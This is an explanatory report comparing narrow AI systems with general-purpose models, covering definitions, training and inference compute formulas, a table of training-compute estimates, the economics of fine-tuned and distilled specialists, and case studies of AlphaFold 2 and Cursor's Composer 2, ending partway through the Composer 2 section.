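# Narrow AI systems and large general-purpose models: compute, human customisation and what the difference means for research

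## What makes an AI system narrow or general?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how many kinds of task they can do. A narrow system does one task or a few very similar ones. For example, it might rank web search results, name the species of an animal in a photograph, or play chess. A general-purpose system can summarise a report, write a computer program and translate a letter, and people can often get it to do another task just by describing it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey guided by over 100 experts, defines the two terms by a similar contrast.

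They also distinguish models from systems. A model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. A system is one or more models and the software around them, such as a chat window, a connection to the web and a filter for harmful content. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that contains several. A company can therefore build a narrow system on top of a general-purpose model.

The terms are not settled. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) prefer "task-specific" to "narrow", and they distinguish the two kinds of model by how developers build them. Developers of a task-specific model begin with the task. They collect examples labelled with the right answer, such as past loans marked as repaid or not, and train the model to reproduce those answers, hoping it will also be right about new cases. Developers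 of a general-purpose model begin with a large amount of data and no particular task in mind. This test and the test of breadth usually classify a model the same way, but some scientific models are hard to classify under either. AlphaFold 3, for example, predicts the structures of several classes of biological molecule. Bengio and colleagues count it as general-purpose because biologists can adapt such models to many different problems. But breadth is a matter of degree, and someone who regards molecular structure as a single domain could as reasonably call the model narrow.

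### How developers train a model

Most current AI models, including narrow ones, are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units that pass numbers from one layer to the next. A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that training adjusts, mainly the strengths of those connections. Developers train the network by showing it examples, measuring how wrong its outputs are, and letting an algorithm adjust the parameters to reduce the error, rather than by writing rules for the task. Engineers measure the computation this takes in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

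Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often pieces of words. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

Pretraining is the first stage in building a general-purpose model and usually the largest. For a leading model, it uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The data are broad and need no labels, because they already contain the answers the model learns to predict. BERT, a language model from Google, learned by filling in words that its developers had hidden from ordinary sentences. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "I like ___ sprouts". Other models learn to predict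 the next word from the words before it. Both methods are forms of self-supervision, and the resulting model is called a base model.

Fine-tuning means training a base model further on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular purpose. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The score may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program gives the right result. Inference means running a trained model to get outputs. Every run uses compute, and it uses more when the model writes out intermediate steps before answering.

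### Breadth and size

Size and generality are separate properties of an AI model, although the best-known general-purpose models are very large. A developer can use any amount of compute to train a model for one skill. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) illustrate this with hypothetical examples. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model must be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". That is hard to check, so the Commission adopted a rule of thumb: a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission also listed exceptions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold, would not count as general-purpose if it could only transcribe speech, only play chess or only model the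 weather.

Small models can also be general. The Commission's threshold of 10²³ FLOP corresponds to a model of about one billion parameters, and the eight reference models behind it had between 600 million and 3.8 billion, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. All eight are much smaller than GPT-3. The Commission also counts a model below the threshold as general-purpose if it handles a wide range of tasks.

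A model's size affects how well it does its many tasks. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, in the same way and on the same kind of text. Scores on most tests rose fairly smoothly with size. The smallest version attempted the same range of tasks as the largest but was worse at them. So a general-purpose model need not be a "frontier" model, one of the most capable of its day. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) separates the two labels on the grounds that generality concerns a model's range of tasks, not its rank among its contemporaries.

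### From one model per task to one model for many

For most of the history of machine learning, researchers built a new model for each new task. Bommasani and colleagues describe how this changed in three steps. In the first, which began in the 1990s, researchers used generic learning algorithms that found patterns in past data but could not handle raw photographs or sentences. Specialists had to write code that turned the pixels or words into more useful quantities, called "features". This feature engineering took expert knowledge of the domain, and most of it could not be reused for the next problem.

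Around 2010, deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, began to displace systems built on hand-designed features. Researchers fed in the pixels directly, and the network learned its own features during training. Results on standard tests improved greatly. One network design could also serve many applications, though each still needed its own training and its own labelled examples. In computer vision, researchers began to routinely pretrain a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then fine-tune it for another task. But people had to label those photographs, and the cost of labelling limited how far researchers could extend the method.

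Self-supervision removed that limit, since unlabelled text is plentiful. BERT appeared at the end of 2018, and within about a year language researchers had largely stopped building a separate model for each problem and were fine-tuning BERT or one of its relatives. Bommasani and colleagues coined the term "foundation model" for models like these, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. They chose the word "foundation" to convey that such a model is unfinished, a base from which others build task-specific models. Companies put foundation models into new products, such as the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, and into old ones, such as Google Search. Bommasani and colleagues also warned that every system adapted from a foundation model may inherit its flaws.

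Fine-tuning still required labelled data for each task, usually thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, according to Brown and colleagues. They pointed out that nobody has such a collection for many useful tasks, such as critiquing a short story. They also warned that a large model trained on a narrow set of examples can learn accidental patterns in them, score well on a test made of similar examples, and then fail on cases from elsewhere.

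Brown and colleagues tried to do without fine-tuning in GPT-3. The user describes the task in the prompt, the text that the model reads, and may add some solved examples. The model then continues the text, and its parameters don't change. They compared giving the model an instruction alone, an instruction with one example, and an instruction with as many examples as would fit into the 2,048 tokens it could take in at once, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly from the instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last figure was the best to that date among models that answered without looking anything up, including fine-tuned ones. GPT-3 did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another, however many examples it had. Still, a person with no training data and no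 access to the parameters could now adapt a model to a new use by writing a paragraph.

### Four routes to a narrow system

A team that wants a system for one task can now get it in four ways.

The oldest way to make a narrow system is to train a model from scratch on data from the domain. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) give the example of a self-driving car, whose network doesn't need the broad body of text that language models train on. The drawback is that a task-specific model usually has to be rebuilt for a new task, as Wang and colleagues observe.

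According to Michaud and colleagues, developers today more often fine-tune a general-purpose model. A hospital group might start with a model that already handles all sorts of images and train it further on a large collection of radiological scans. The group can do this without knowing how the original developers built the model, and even if those developers didn't have hospitals in mind.

Developers can also make a smaller model from a large one. In distillation, they train a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". In pruning, they remove parts of the trained network and usually retrain what is left. A coding assistant is an obvious candidate. The large models that now do this work can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking, and a programmer's employer pays to run the whole model. A student trained only on the teacher's answers to programming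 questions could be much cheaper to run.

The remaining route is to write software around a model without changing the model itself. A shop that wants a customer-service chatbot can rent access to another company's general-purpose model and add a prompt that describes the job, a search function that fetches the relevant page of the returns policy, and a filter on what the chatbot may send. Engineers call such software scaffolding when it lets a model plan, use tools or act.

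Teams often combine these methods, and the resulting systems are narrow to different degrees. A driving network trained from scratch has learned nothing about cooking, whereas the shop's chatbot runs on a model that has, and only the prompt and filters restrict it to returns. Fine-tuning falls somewhere between. Wang and colleagues still class a fine-tuned general-purpose model as general-purpose because it still relies on the broad internal representation from pretraining.

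### Human customisation

However an AI system is built, people do work to fit it to its task, and "human customisation" is a convenient name for all of this work. They choose, clean and label data. They design the network's architecture (the arrangement of its parts) or pick an existing one. In reinforcement learning, they decide what earns a reward. They also write the prompts and the surrounding software, and check the outputs. Engineers say there is a "human in the loop" when people label, correct or approve outputs, whether in training or in use.

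General-purpose models also need a great deal of this work. Bengio and colleagues describe the stage after pretraining as highly labour-intensive, although artificial data are starting to reduce the labour needed. Work on a general-purpose model improves it for all its users, whereas a radiologist who labels scans for one hospital's system may improve only that system.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) defines narrowness entirely by the need for human adaptation. Under this definition, a system is narrow if people must fit it to each new context, whether by prompting, fine-tuning or building a search pipeline, so most foundation models are narrow. The definition draws attention to human work that talk of "general" AI tends to hide, but it also puts a chess program and GPT-5 in the same class, so it is little help in comparing them. It is better to measure breadth of tasks and amount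 of human work separately, so that researchers can study how they relate to each other and to compute.

Compute has replaced human work before. Computer vision specialists spent years writing features by hand, and then larger networks, with more data and faster chips, learned better ones. It is less clear how far human work can replace compute. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can spend. Many more have good data about one domain and people who understand it. Michaud and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the most competent systems in any particular domain were general ones, but also that in many domains, data from the domain alone are enough to train a specialised model. Any comparison of the two kinds of system therefore has to establish whether human work and domain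 data can replace compute, and for which tasks.

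## How much compute does each kind take to train and to run?

The compute that a language model needs depends mostly on how many parameters it has and how many tokens pass through it. For each token, the model multiplies numbers by its parameters and adds up the results. That makes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a model with N parameters performs about 2N FLOP per token. Engineers call this a forward pass, and inference consists of little else. In training, every forward pass comes with a backward pass, in which the algorithm works out how to adjust each parameter, and the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward one. For a model that learns from D tokens, this gives two working formulas:

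- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D FLOP
- inference compute ≈ 2 × N FLOP per token

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) set out this way of counting. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for methods of predicting how models improve with scale, still uses the factor of 6, and *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) applies it to models trained on chemical data instead of prose. For GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the formulas give about 3.2×10²³ FLOP for training and 3.5×10¹¹ FLOP for each token processed after training.

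Some large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for the nonprofit research institute's database of AI models, counts only the active parameters of these models. A mixture with 200 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active, therefore takes about as much compute per token as a "dense" model with 20 billion, which uses all its parameters for every token. The chips still have to hold all 200 billion in memory.

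Reinforcement learning fits the training formula less well because the model must first generate the attempts that the algorithm scores. Generating an attempt takes 2N FLOP per token and training on it takes another 6N, but developers may discard many attempts without training on them.

### Where the formulas fail

Neither formula includes all the compute used by attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with the others in its context. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives the missing term as 2 × layers × context length × width, where width is how many numbers the network uses to represent a token. This term can be ignored when the width is much more than a twelfth of the context length. In a network 4,096 wide that processes 2,048 tokens at once, attention adds about 4% to the forward pass. If the same network processes 128,000 tokens, the missing term is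 about 2.6 times as large as 2N, so the simple formula greatly underestimates the compute.

Vocabulary causes a smaller error, but it matters more for narrow systems because many of them are small. A language model converts input tokens into numbers and chooses each output token from its whole vocabulary, and a small model needs nearly as large a vocabulary as a big one. According to *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), leaving out these steps can bias estimates for small models. The original Transformer was a 2017 translation system whose design most language models now follow. When Epoch AI counted its operations layer by layer, choosing the output token accounted for about a fifth of the forward pass. The full count came to 7.0×10¹⁸ FLOP, whereas 6 × N × D with all 213 million parameters gives 9.6×10¹⁸. The formula's result is too high because it includes parameters that the model only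 looks up in a table.

The errors can be much larger outside language. An image-recognition network slides the same small filters across every part of a picture, so it uses each parameter many times per example. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) found 1,111 FLOP per parameter for each training example in ResNets, a common family of image networks. Multiplying parameters by pictures by 6 would therefore underestimate their training compute by a factor of more than 100.

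Protein models can fail the rule for another reason. AlphaFold 3 has only about 500 million parameters, but it keeps a record for every pair of units in a molecule, and its attention step relates those pairs to further units. Its compute and memory therefore grow with the cube of the molecule's length. *MegaFold* (La, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that each training step of an open-source version of AlphaFold 3 took about a hundred times as long as one of BLOOM-560M, a language model of almost the same size. Doubling the molecule's length from 96 units to 192 increased the memory needed for the attention step by a factor of 6.6, and above 590 units training ran out of memory. Some of the extra time came from running tens of thousands of tiny jobs that left the chips poorly occupied, and from loading and preparing biological data, which took up on average 38% of each step.

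As with the image networks, parameter count alone is a poor guide to how much compute is used by weather models that work on a grid of the globe. Halving the grid spacing sends about four times as many points through the same parameters.

### Training compute from translation to the frontier

When the formula doesn't apply, or a developer hasn't published the parameter count, researchers can estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, how long they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed they reached. Epoch AI puts this fraction at 30 to 50% for large training runs. For OpenAI's image model ImageGPT, Epoch AI multiplied 2,500 days of Nvidia V100 chip time by a peak of 1.25×10¹⁴ FLOP per second and an assumed 30%, and got 8.1×10²¹ FLOP.

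A similar calculation gives a rough range for AlphaFold 3. La and colleagues cite a training time of 11 days on 128 GPUs, the chips most developers use to train AI. If those were V100s running at 30% of their peak speed, training took about 5×10²¹ FLOP. If they were Nvidia's later H100s, which have a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, training took about 4×10²² FLOP at the same 30%. Both figures may be too high because the program made poor use of the chips' capacity.

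If the hardware is secret too, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute is known. When its researchers checked the method on models whose compute they knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the database, lists the estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3 for the best, 10 for the middling and 31 for the speculative. Epoch AI's documentation gives the GPT-4 figure as an example of a speculative estimate because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware.

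The table below compares single-domain systems with general-purpose ones. The GPT-2 figure comes from Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?*. The figures for GPT-1 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, are New York Times estimates. Parekh (2026) reports them in *AI* without giving the method used.

| System | What it handles | Training compute (FLOP) | Source |
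|---|---|---|---|
| Original Transformer | translation | 7.0×10¹⁸ | Epoch AI |
| GPT-1 | text | 1.8×10¹⁹ | Parekh |
| GPT-2 | text | 2.3×10²¹ | Construction Physics |
| ImageGPT | images | 8.1×10²¹ | Epoch AI |
| AlphaFold 3 | molecular structure | roughly 5×10²¹ to 4×10²² | arithmetic from La and colleagues |
| ESM2-15B | protein sequences | 10²² or more | Epoch AI |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | images from text | under 10²³ | Epoch AI |
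| GPT-3 | text, many tasks | 3.2×10²³ | 6 × N × D |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | protein sequences | 6×10²³ | Epoch AI |
| Llama 3, smallest version | text, many tasks | 7.2×10²³ | Epoch AI |
| Movie Gen | video | just under 10²⁵ | Epoch AI |
| GPT-4 | text and images, many tasks | 2.1×10²⁵ | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | text and images, many tasks | about 5×10²⁶ | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | many tasks | nearly 10²⁷ | Parekh |

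In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed the training run for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known. It estimated that the run used 246 million hours of H100 time and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost $490 million. These estimates are quite uncertain because xAI's public statements about the run are vague. If the newspaper's figure is right, training GPT-6 Astra took about twice as much compute as training Grok 4.

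Breadth and compute are only loosely related in this table. Movie Gen, Meta's video generator, took more than ten times as much compute as the smallest Llama 3, which can attempt far more kinds of task. The models trained with the most compute, however, are all general. Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and by mid-2025 had listed 33, none of them for biology, audio or game-playing.

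Biology allows a closer comparison, because broad and specialised models exist in the same field. Protein language models learn from raw sequences of amino acids much as GPT-3 learned from text, and biologists then adapt them to various uses. Specialised models predict one property, such as a protein's structure. Epoch AI found that the top protein language models use about ten times as much training compute as the top specialised models. It compared the four largest models of each kind at any given time, using a dataset of 361 biology models, 163 of which had compute estimates. Villalobos and Atanasov, who announced an expansion of this dataset in 2025, classed ESM3 as a foundation model and AlphaFold 3 as a specialised one.

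The two kinds of model also differ in architecture and data, so the tenfold gap can't be attributed to generality alone. Data may explain much of it. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* counted about 7 billion known protein sequences but only 213,000 experimentally determined structures, a number that was growing by 6.5% a year. A model that learns from these structures therefore has far less to train on. It is also unclear whether the gap is widening. Compute for the four largest protein language models has lately grown by a factor of 3.7 a year, against 2.2 for the specialised models, but the error ranges overlap widely, and among the ten largest of each kind the specialised models grew faster.

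A shortage of chips can't fully explain why developers use less compute on biology models. Epoch AI noted that Meta and Google DeepMind, which both build protein models, regularly used ten or a hundred times as much compute on models for other purposes.

### Compute inherited from a base model

Every system in the table was trained from scratch, but most developers no longer make narrow systems that way. Suppose a hospital starts with a base model of 8 billion parameters that another company trained on 15 trillion tokens. Pretraining took 6 × 8×10⁹ × 15×10¹² = 7.2×10²³ FLOP, the same as the smallest Llama 3 in the table. The hospital then fine-tunes all the parameters on 10 million tokens of its own reports, which takes 6 × 8×10⁹ × 10⁷ = 4.8×10¹⁷ FLOP, 1.5 million times less than pretraining.

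The hospital's fine-tuning takes 27 minutes on a single H100 running at 30% of its peak, and costs about a dollar at a rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining the base model takes about 670,000 hours on the same chip, which costs about $1.3 million.

Training the hospital's system therefore took 4.8×10¹⁷ FLOP if one counts only the fine-tuning, or slightly more than 7.2×10²³ if one includes the base model. A finance director planning the project needs the smaller figure, while the larger one measures the computation that produced the system's grasp of English and medicine. Epoch AI sensibly includes the base model in a system's total and records the fine-tuning separately. Anyone who compares only the hospital's 27 minutes of fine-tuning with the training of GPT-4, and concludes that narrow systems need hardly any compute, has left out nearly all the compute the hospital's system depends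 on.

Because the base model serves many users, its training compute can fairly be divided among the models fine-tuned from it. If a thousand organisations each fine-tune the same base, each one's share is 7.2×10²⁰ FLOP, still 1,500 times the compute the hospital itself added. The two amounts would be equal only if there were 1.5 million fine-tuned models.

Other ways of adapting a model change the compute used for adaptation but not the much larger amount used for pretraining. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original parameters fixed and trains small added matrices. It skips about half of the backward pass, so it takes about 4N FLOP per token instead of 6N. Distillation also requires compute to run the teacher. If a teacher of 70 billion parameters writes the 10 million training tokens, that takes 1.4×10¹⁸ FLOP, about three times as much as training the student on them. The student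 then depends on the teacher's pretraining as well as its own.

### When a specialist pays for itself

Developers usually accept this extra training because a smaller model takes less compute to run. Suppose a company answers its customers with a dense general-purpose model of 70 billion parameters, and a specialist model of 8 billion could do the job equally well. The large model takes 1.4×10¹¹ FLOP per token and the small one 1.6×10¹⁰, so switching would save the company 1.24×10¹¹ FLOP per token.

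If the company trains the specialist from scratch on 1 trillion tokens, training takes 4.8×10²² FLOP, and the specialist must process about 390 billion tokens in use to save that much compute. If the company fine-tunes an existing 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, as the hospital did, it breaks even after about 4 million tokens. At 1,000 tokens per conversation, the break-even points are about 390 million conversations for training from scratch and 4,000 for fine-tuning. A shop with 1,000 conversations a day would take more than a thousand years to reach the first and four days to reach the second.

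The calculation has a simple general form. A specialist with N_s parameters that replaces a general model with N_g pays for itself after

3 × D × N_s ÷ (N_g − N_s) tokens,

where D is the number of tokens in the specialist's training. With 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, this comes to 0.39 × D. The specialist has to process about 39% as many tokens in use as it did in training.

The result depends heavily on which model the specialist replaces. If that model is a mixture of experts with 20 billion active parameters, the multiplier rises from 0.39 to 2, and the specialist trained from scratch needs 2 trillion tokens to break even. It never breaks even against a mixture with 8 billion active parameters or fewer. The number of tokens per answer also matters, because an 8-billion-parameter model that writes nine times as many intermediate steps as the 70-billion-parameter one uses more compute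 per question.

Epoch AI reports that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance with a language model has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. Even a ninefold fall is about as large as the difference in running cost between the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter models. A company that needs three years to recover its training costs is therefore betting that no cheaper general model will match its own within that time. Owners of fine-tuned specialist models face less of this risk, because they can repeat the fine-tuning on a newer base model for a few dollars of compute.

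### Final runs and the research behind them

Each of these sums covers only one successful training run. Developers also pay for smaller-scale experiments, artificial training data, failed runs and models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share of R&D compute spending that went on the final runs of released models. For OpenAI in 2024, it was 9.6% of about $5 billion. They could also estimate it for two Chinese companies, MiniMax (22.6% of $141 million) and Z.ai (12.3% of $216 million), because both had to disclose their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

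These are shares of money, and shares of FLOP could differ. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more than a final run does, so a dollar of research probably buys fewer operations. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost Denain and Wu could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, but that is a lower bound because they couldn't remove the research behind those models from the total.

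The compute used in final training runs can fall while the total used in development rises. GPT-5's final training run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more overall, because OpenAI's research spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

We don't know whether the same proportions hold for narrow systems, because the three companies in Denain and Wu's sample all build general-purpose models. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what works and skip much of the exploration. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. A team that trains a narrow system with a well-known architecture might also be able to skip much of the exploration, but a team that invents an architecture for a new scientific problem, as AlphaFold's designers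 did, has no existing design to copy.

For fine-tuning, the final run's share of compute may well be lower than OpenAI's, but this matters little because the runs are so small. If the hospital tried 50 combinations of data and settings and kept the best, the final run would be 2% of the total, but all 50 runs together would take less than a day on one chip. The share matters more for the company that trains its specialist from scratch. If its final run is a tenth of what it spends on compute, its break-even point rises from 390 billion tokens to almost 4 trillion.

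### Price and energy per query

Inference accounts for a large share of the compute used for general-purpose models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for research and development. If final training runs still took about a tenth of the research and development half, OpenAI used several times as much compute that year to run its models as to train the ones it released.

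The best-known claim about how much a smaller model saves comes from *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by researchers at the chip maker Nvidia. It concerns agents, systems in which a language model calls software tools to carry out a task. The researchers argue that a small model can handle most of an agent's calls to its model, because they are repetitive and narrow, such as filling in a form for another program. They say that serving a model with 7 billion parameters involves 10 to 30 times less delay, energy and FLOP than serving one with 70 to 175 billion.

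They took this range from earlier work rather than measuring it, but it is close to what the inference formula predicts, since models with 70 billion and 175 billion parameters are 10 and 25 times the size of one with 7 billion. Some of the individual comparisons they collect come out higher or lower. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, ran about 15 times faster than 30-billion-parameter models with similar scores on common-sense reasoning and programming, a larger gain than the ratio of sizes would suggest. Nvidia's own Hymba, with 1.5 billion parameters, processed 3.5 times as many tokens per second as ordinary models of its size, so speed depends on architecture as well as parameter count.

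None of this quite compares narrow systems with general ones. Phi-2 handles a fairly wide range of tasks, and it uses less compute because it is small. A model fine-tuned for one task without being made smaller uses as much compute per token as before. Narrowing a system reduces inference compute only when it lets the developer use fewer parameters or fewer tokens.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of energy use. In its estimate for Grok 4, Epoch AI started from the H100's maximum draw of 700 watts and allowed for other equipment, cooling and the fact that chips rarely draw their maximum, which gives about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. If a chip serving answers reaches a tenth of its peak speed, 1,000 tokens take about 0.06 watt-hours on the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.5 on the 70-billion one. Both figures could easily be off by a factor of several, because a chip's speed varies so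 much with the workload. The ratio between them is more reliable, provided both models keep their chips equally busy.

The saving from a small specialist model often disappears when its hardware is not fully used. TechTarget's *SLM vs. LLM* repeats Nvidia's range of 10 to 30 on the condition that it is. A company that rents access to a large model shares the chips with thousands of other customers, so they are rarely idle. A company that runs its own small model pays for the chip even when nobody is using it. On the assumptions above and at $2 an hour, a million tokens cost about 9 cents from the small model and 78 cents from the large one when both are busy. If the small model's chip is busy only 5% as much of the time, its million tokens cost $1.80. The two models cost the same at about 11%, which is 8 divided by 70. The price of a rented model also includes the supplier's profit, so the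 small model breaks even at a lower percentage than this.

Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told TechTarget that a firm with many small models has to connect and coordinate them, which could cancel the savings in money and time. He also pointed out that small models need training on the company's own data to be effective. Neither expense appears in a FLOP count. For a fine-tuned system, where the compute may cost a dollar, staff time is likely to be almost the whole expense.

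### Routing between small and large models

A company can use both small and large models and send each task to one or the other, which engineers call routing. The Nvidia researchers recommend using small models by default and calling a large one only when a task needs broad reasoning or open conversation. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends the same arrangement and lists long documents, multi-step reasoning and safety-critical judgements as cases for the large model.

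How much compute this saves depends on how often the large model is needed. Suppose every question goes first to the 8-billion-parameter specialist, and a fraction p then goes on to the 70-billion-parameter model. The average compute per question is proportional to 8 + 70p, compared with 70 for sending everything to the large model. If one question in ten needs the large model, the company's compute use falls by a factor of 4.7. If one in five does, it falls by a factor of 3.2, compared with 8.75 if the specialist handled every question alone. The arrangement stops saving compute when about 89% of questions go on to the large model.

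A router that can tell hard questions from easy ones in advance avoids running the small model on the hard ones, but this saves only a little more compute. With one question in five going to the large model, the saving rises from a factor of 3.2 to 3.4. Routing mistakes matter more. Sending easy questions to the large model raises p and wastes compute. Leaving hard questions with the small model uses less compute but gives customers wrong answers, so a measured saving can be judged only alongside accuracy on the same questions.

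## What work do people do to build each kind?

When a hospital can fine-tune a model for a dollar of compute, nearly all of the cost is people's time. How a team spends that time depends on whether it starts from scratch or from an existing model. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, from scratch with a network of its own design. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its programming model Composer 2 on another company's general-purpose model. Both teams published detailed accounts of their work.

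### AlphaFold 2: a network designed for one problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Biologists had tried for more than 50 years to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, described a system that can usually do so. In a blind test in 2020, its median error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entrant.

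The designers first had to choose the inputs. Besides the protein's own sequence, they gave the network an alignment of related sequences, mostly from other organisms. The alignment contains clues to the protein's shape, because when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other. If biologists already knew the structure of a similar protein, the network could use that as well.

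Good alignments need large databases, so the team built one. They gathered 2.4 billion sequences from existing collections, grouped those that were at least 30% identical, and discarded groups with fewer than three members. People chose each of these thresholds. The team then added sequences from another collection and aligned each group. The finished database has about 66 million protein families.

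Jumper and colleagues tested how much the databases mattered by removing them at prediction time. They measured accuracy on a 100-point scale of how well a predicted backbone matches the real one. It fell by 0.4 points without their own database, 0.7 without the public database MGnify, and 6.1 without either. Accuracy barely changed for most proteins, but fell by more than 20 points for a few. The network does much worse when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences, and having more than 100 helps little.

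The designers also built geometry into the network. Its first stage keeps one record of the aligned sequences and another of every pair of amino acids, and repeatedly uses each to update the other. If amino acid A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. The designers made this rule easy to learn by having the network update its record of A and C using its records of A and B and of B and C, but they didn't force the network's numbers to satisfy the rule.

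The second stage turns these records into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid object with its own position and direction, and at first it ignores the bonds that hold the chain together, so the network can correct one part of the protein without moving the rest. The designers add a penalty for broken bonds only late in training, and a conventional physics program repairs any that remain. This stage also uses a form of attention whose result stays the same when the whole protein is rotated or moved. The prediction then goes back through the entire network up to three more times, which the designers call recycling.

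AlphaFold 2 was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive with structures for about 100,000 different proteins. Working out one structure by experiment takes months to years. Even at two months each, 100,000 structures would take about 17,000 years of work, far more than the paper's 34 authors could have put in. The largest human contribution to AlphaFold 2 was therefore work that other scientists had already done for their own purposes.

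The team added to these data by training the network on its own predictions. A first version predicted structures for 355,993 sequences, and the team kept the high-confidence predictions. They then trained the same design again from scratch, taking 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from experiments. To stop the new network from copying the old one, they gave it cropped proteins and alignments with fewer sequences. They also hid parts of the alignments and trained the network to fill them in, much as BERT fills in missing words.

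### What each part of AlphaFold 2 contributed

Jumper and colleagues ran ablations, removing parts of the design and measuring the loss of accuracy. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who had reviewed the paper, discussed the results in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021). He was shocked that removing the rotation-proof attention did so little. He thought removing recycling alone also did little, but removing both reduced accuracy considerably. One of his readers, however, thought the published chart showed a large loss from removing recycling alone. AlQuraishi also found that filling in hidden parts of the alignment mattered most for proteins with few known relatives, but did not help those with none.

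In AlphaFold's ablations, removing the two databases separately lowered the score by 0.4 and 0.7 points, 1.1 in total, but removing both lowered it by 6.1. *Starting at Go*, a commentary on AlphaFold, concludes from the ablations that the mechanisms' contributions largely add up to the whole, which doesn't fit these results well. The attention step and recycling overlap in the same way if AlQuraishi is right about them. Removing one part at a time can therefore make a part look dispensable when another part makes up for its absence.

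AlQuraishi estimated that academic researchers would have needed at least five or six more years to match AlphaFold 2. He attributed this lead to ideas and software engineering more than to hardware. The main training run took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips.

Some of this design work proved unnecessary. In AlphaFold 3 (2024), Google DeepMind gave the sequence alignment a much smaller role. It also replaced the rigid objects and their special attention with a diffusion model, which starts from random atom positions and corrects them step by step. The old rules for amino acids wouldn't have suited the other molecules that AlphaFold 3 handles. The other tools covered in the review *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* predict only proteins. The developers taught the network about rotation by showing it randomly rotated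 examples, but they kept the record of pairs and its triangular updates.

### Composer 2: a general model turned into a programmer

Cursor built Composer 2 from an existing model, so it didn't have to design a network or teach it to read. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) begins with the choice of that base model. The team compared candidates on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, their programming knowledge, and how well they tracked a program's state, and also considered how fast each would run. They chose Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active.

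The team then continued pretraining the model, mostly on code, in three phases. The first and longest used passages of up to about 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase extended this to about 256,000 so that the model could work with large collections of files. The last was a brief round of fine-tuning on selected programming tasks. The team had checked on a smaller model that continued pretraining was worthwhile. They gave three copies different amounts of it, followed by the same reinforcement learning, and the copies that predicted code better later received higher rewards.

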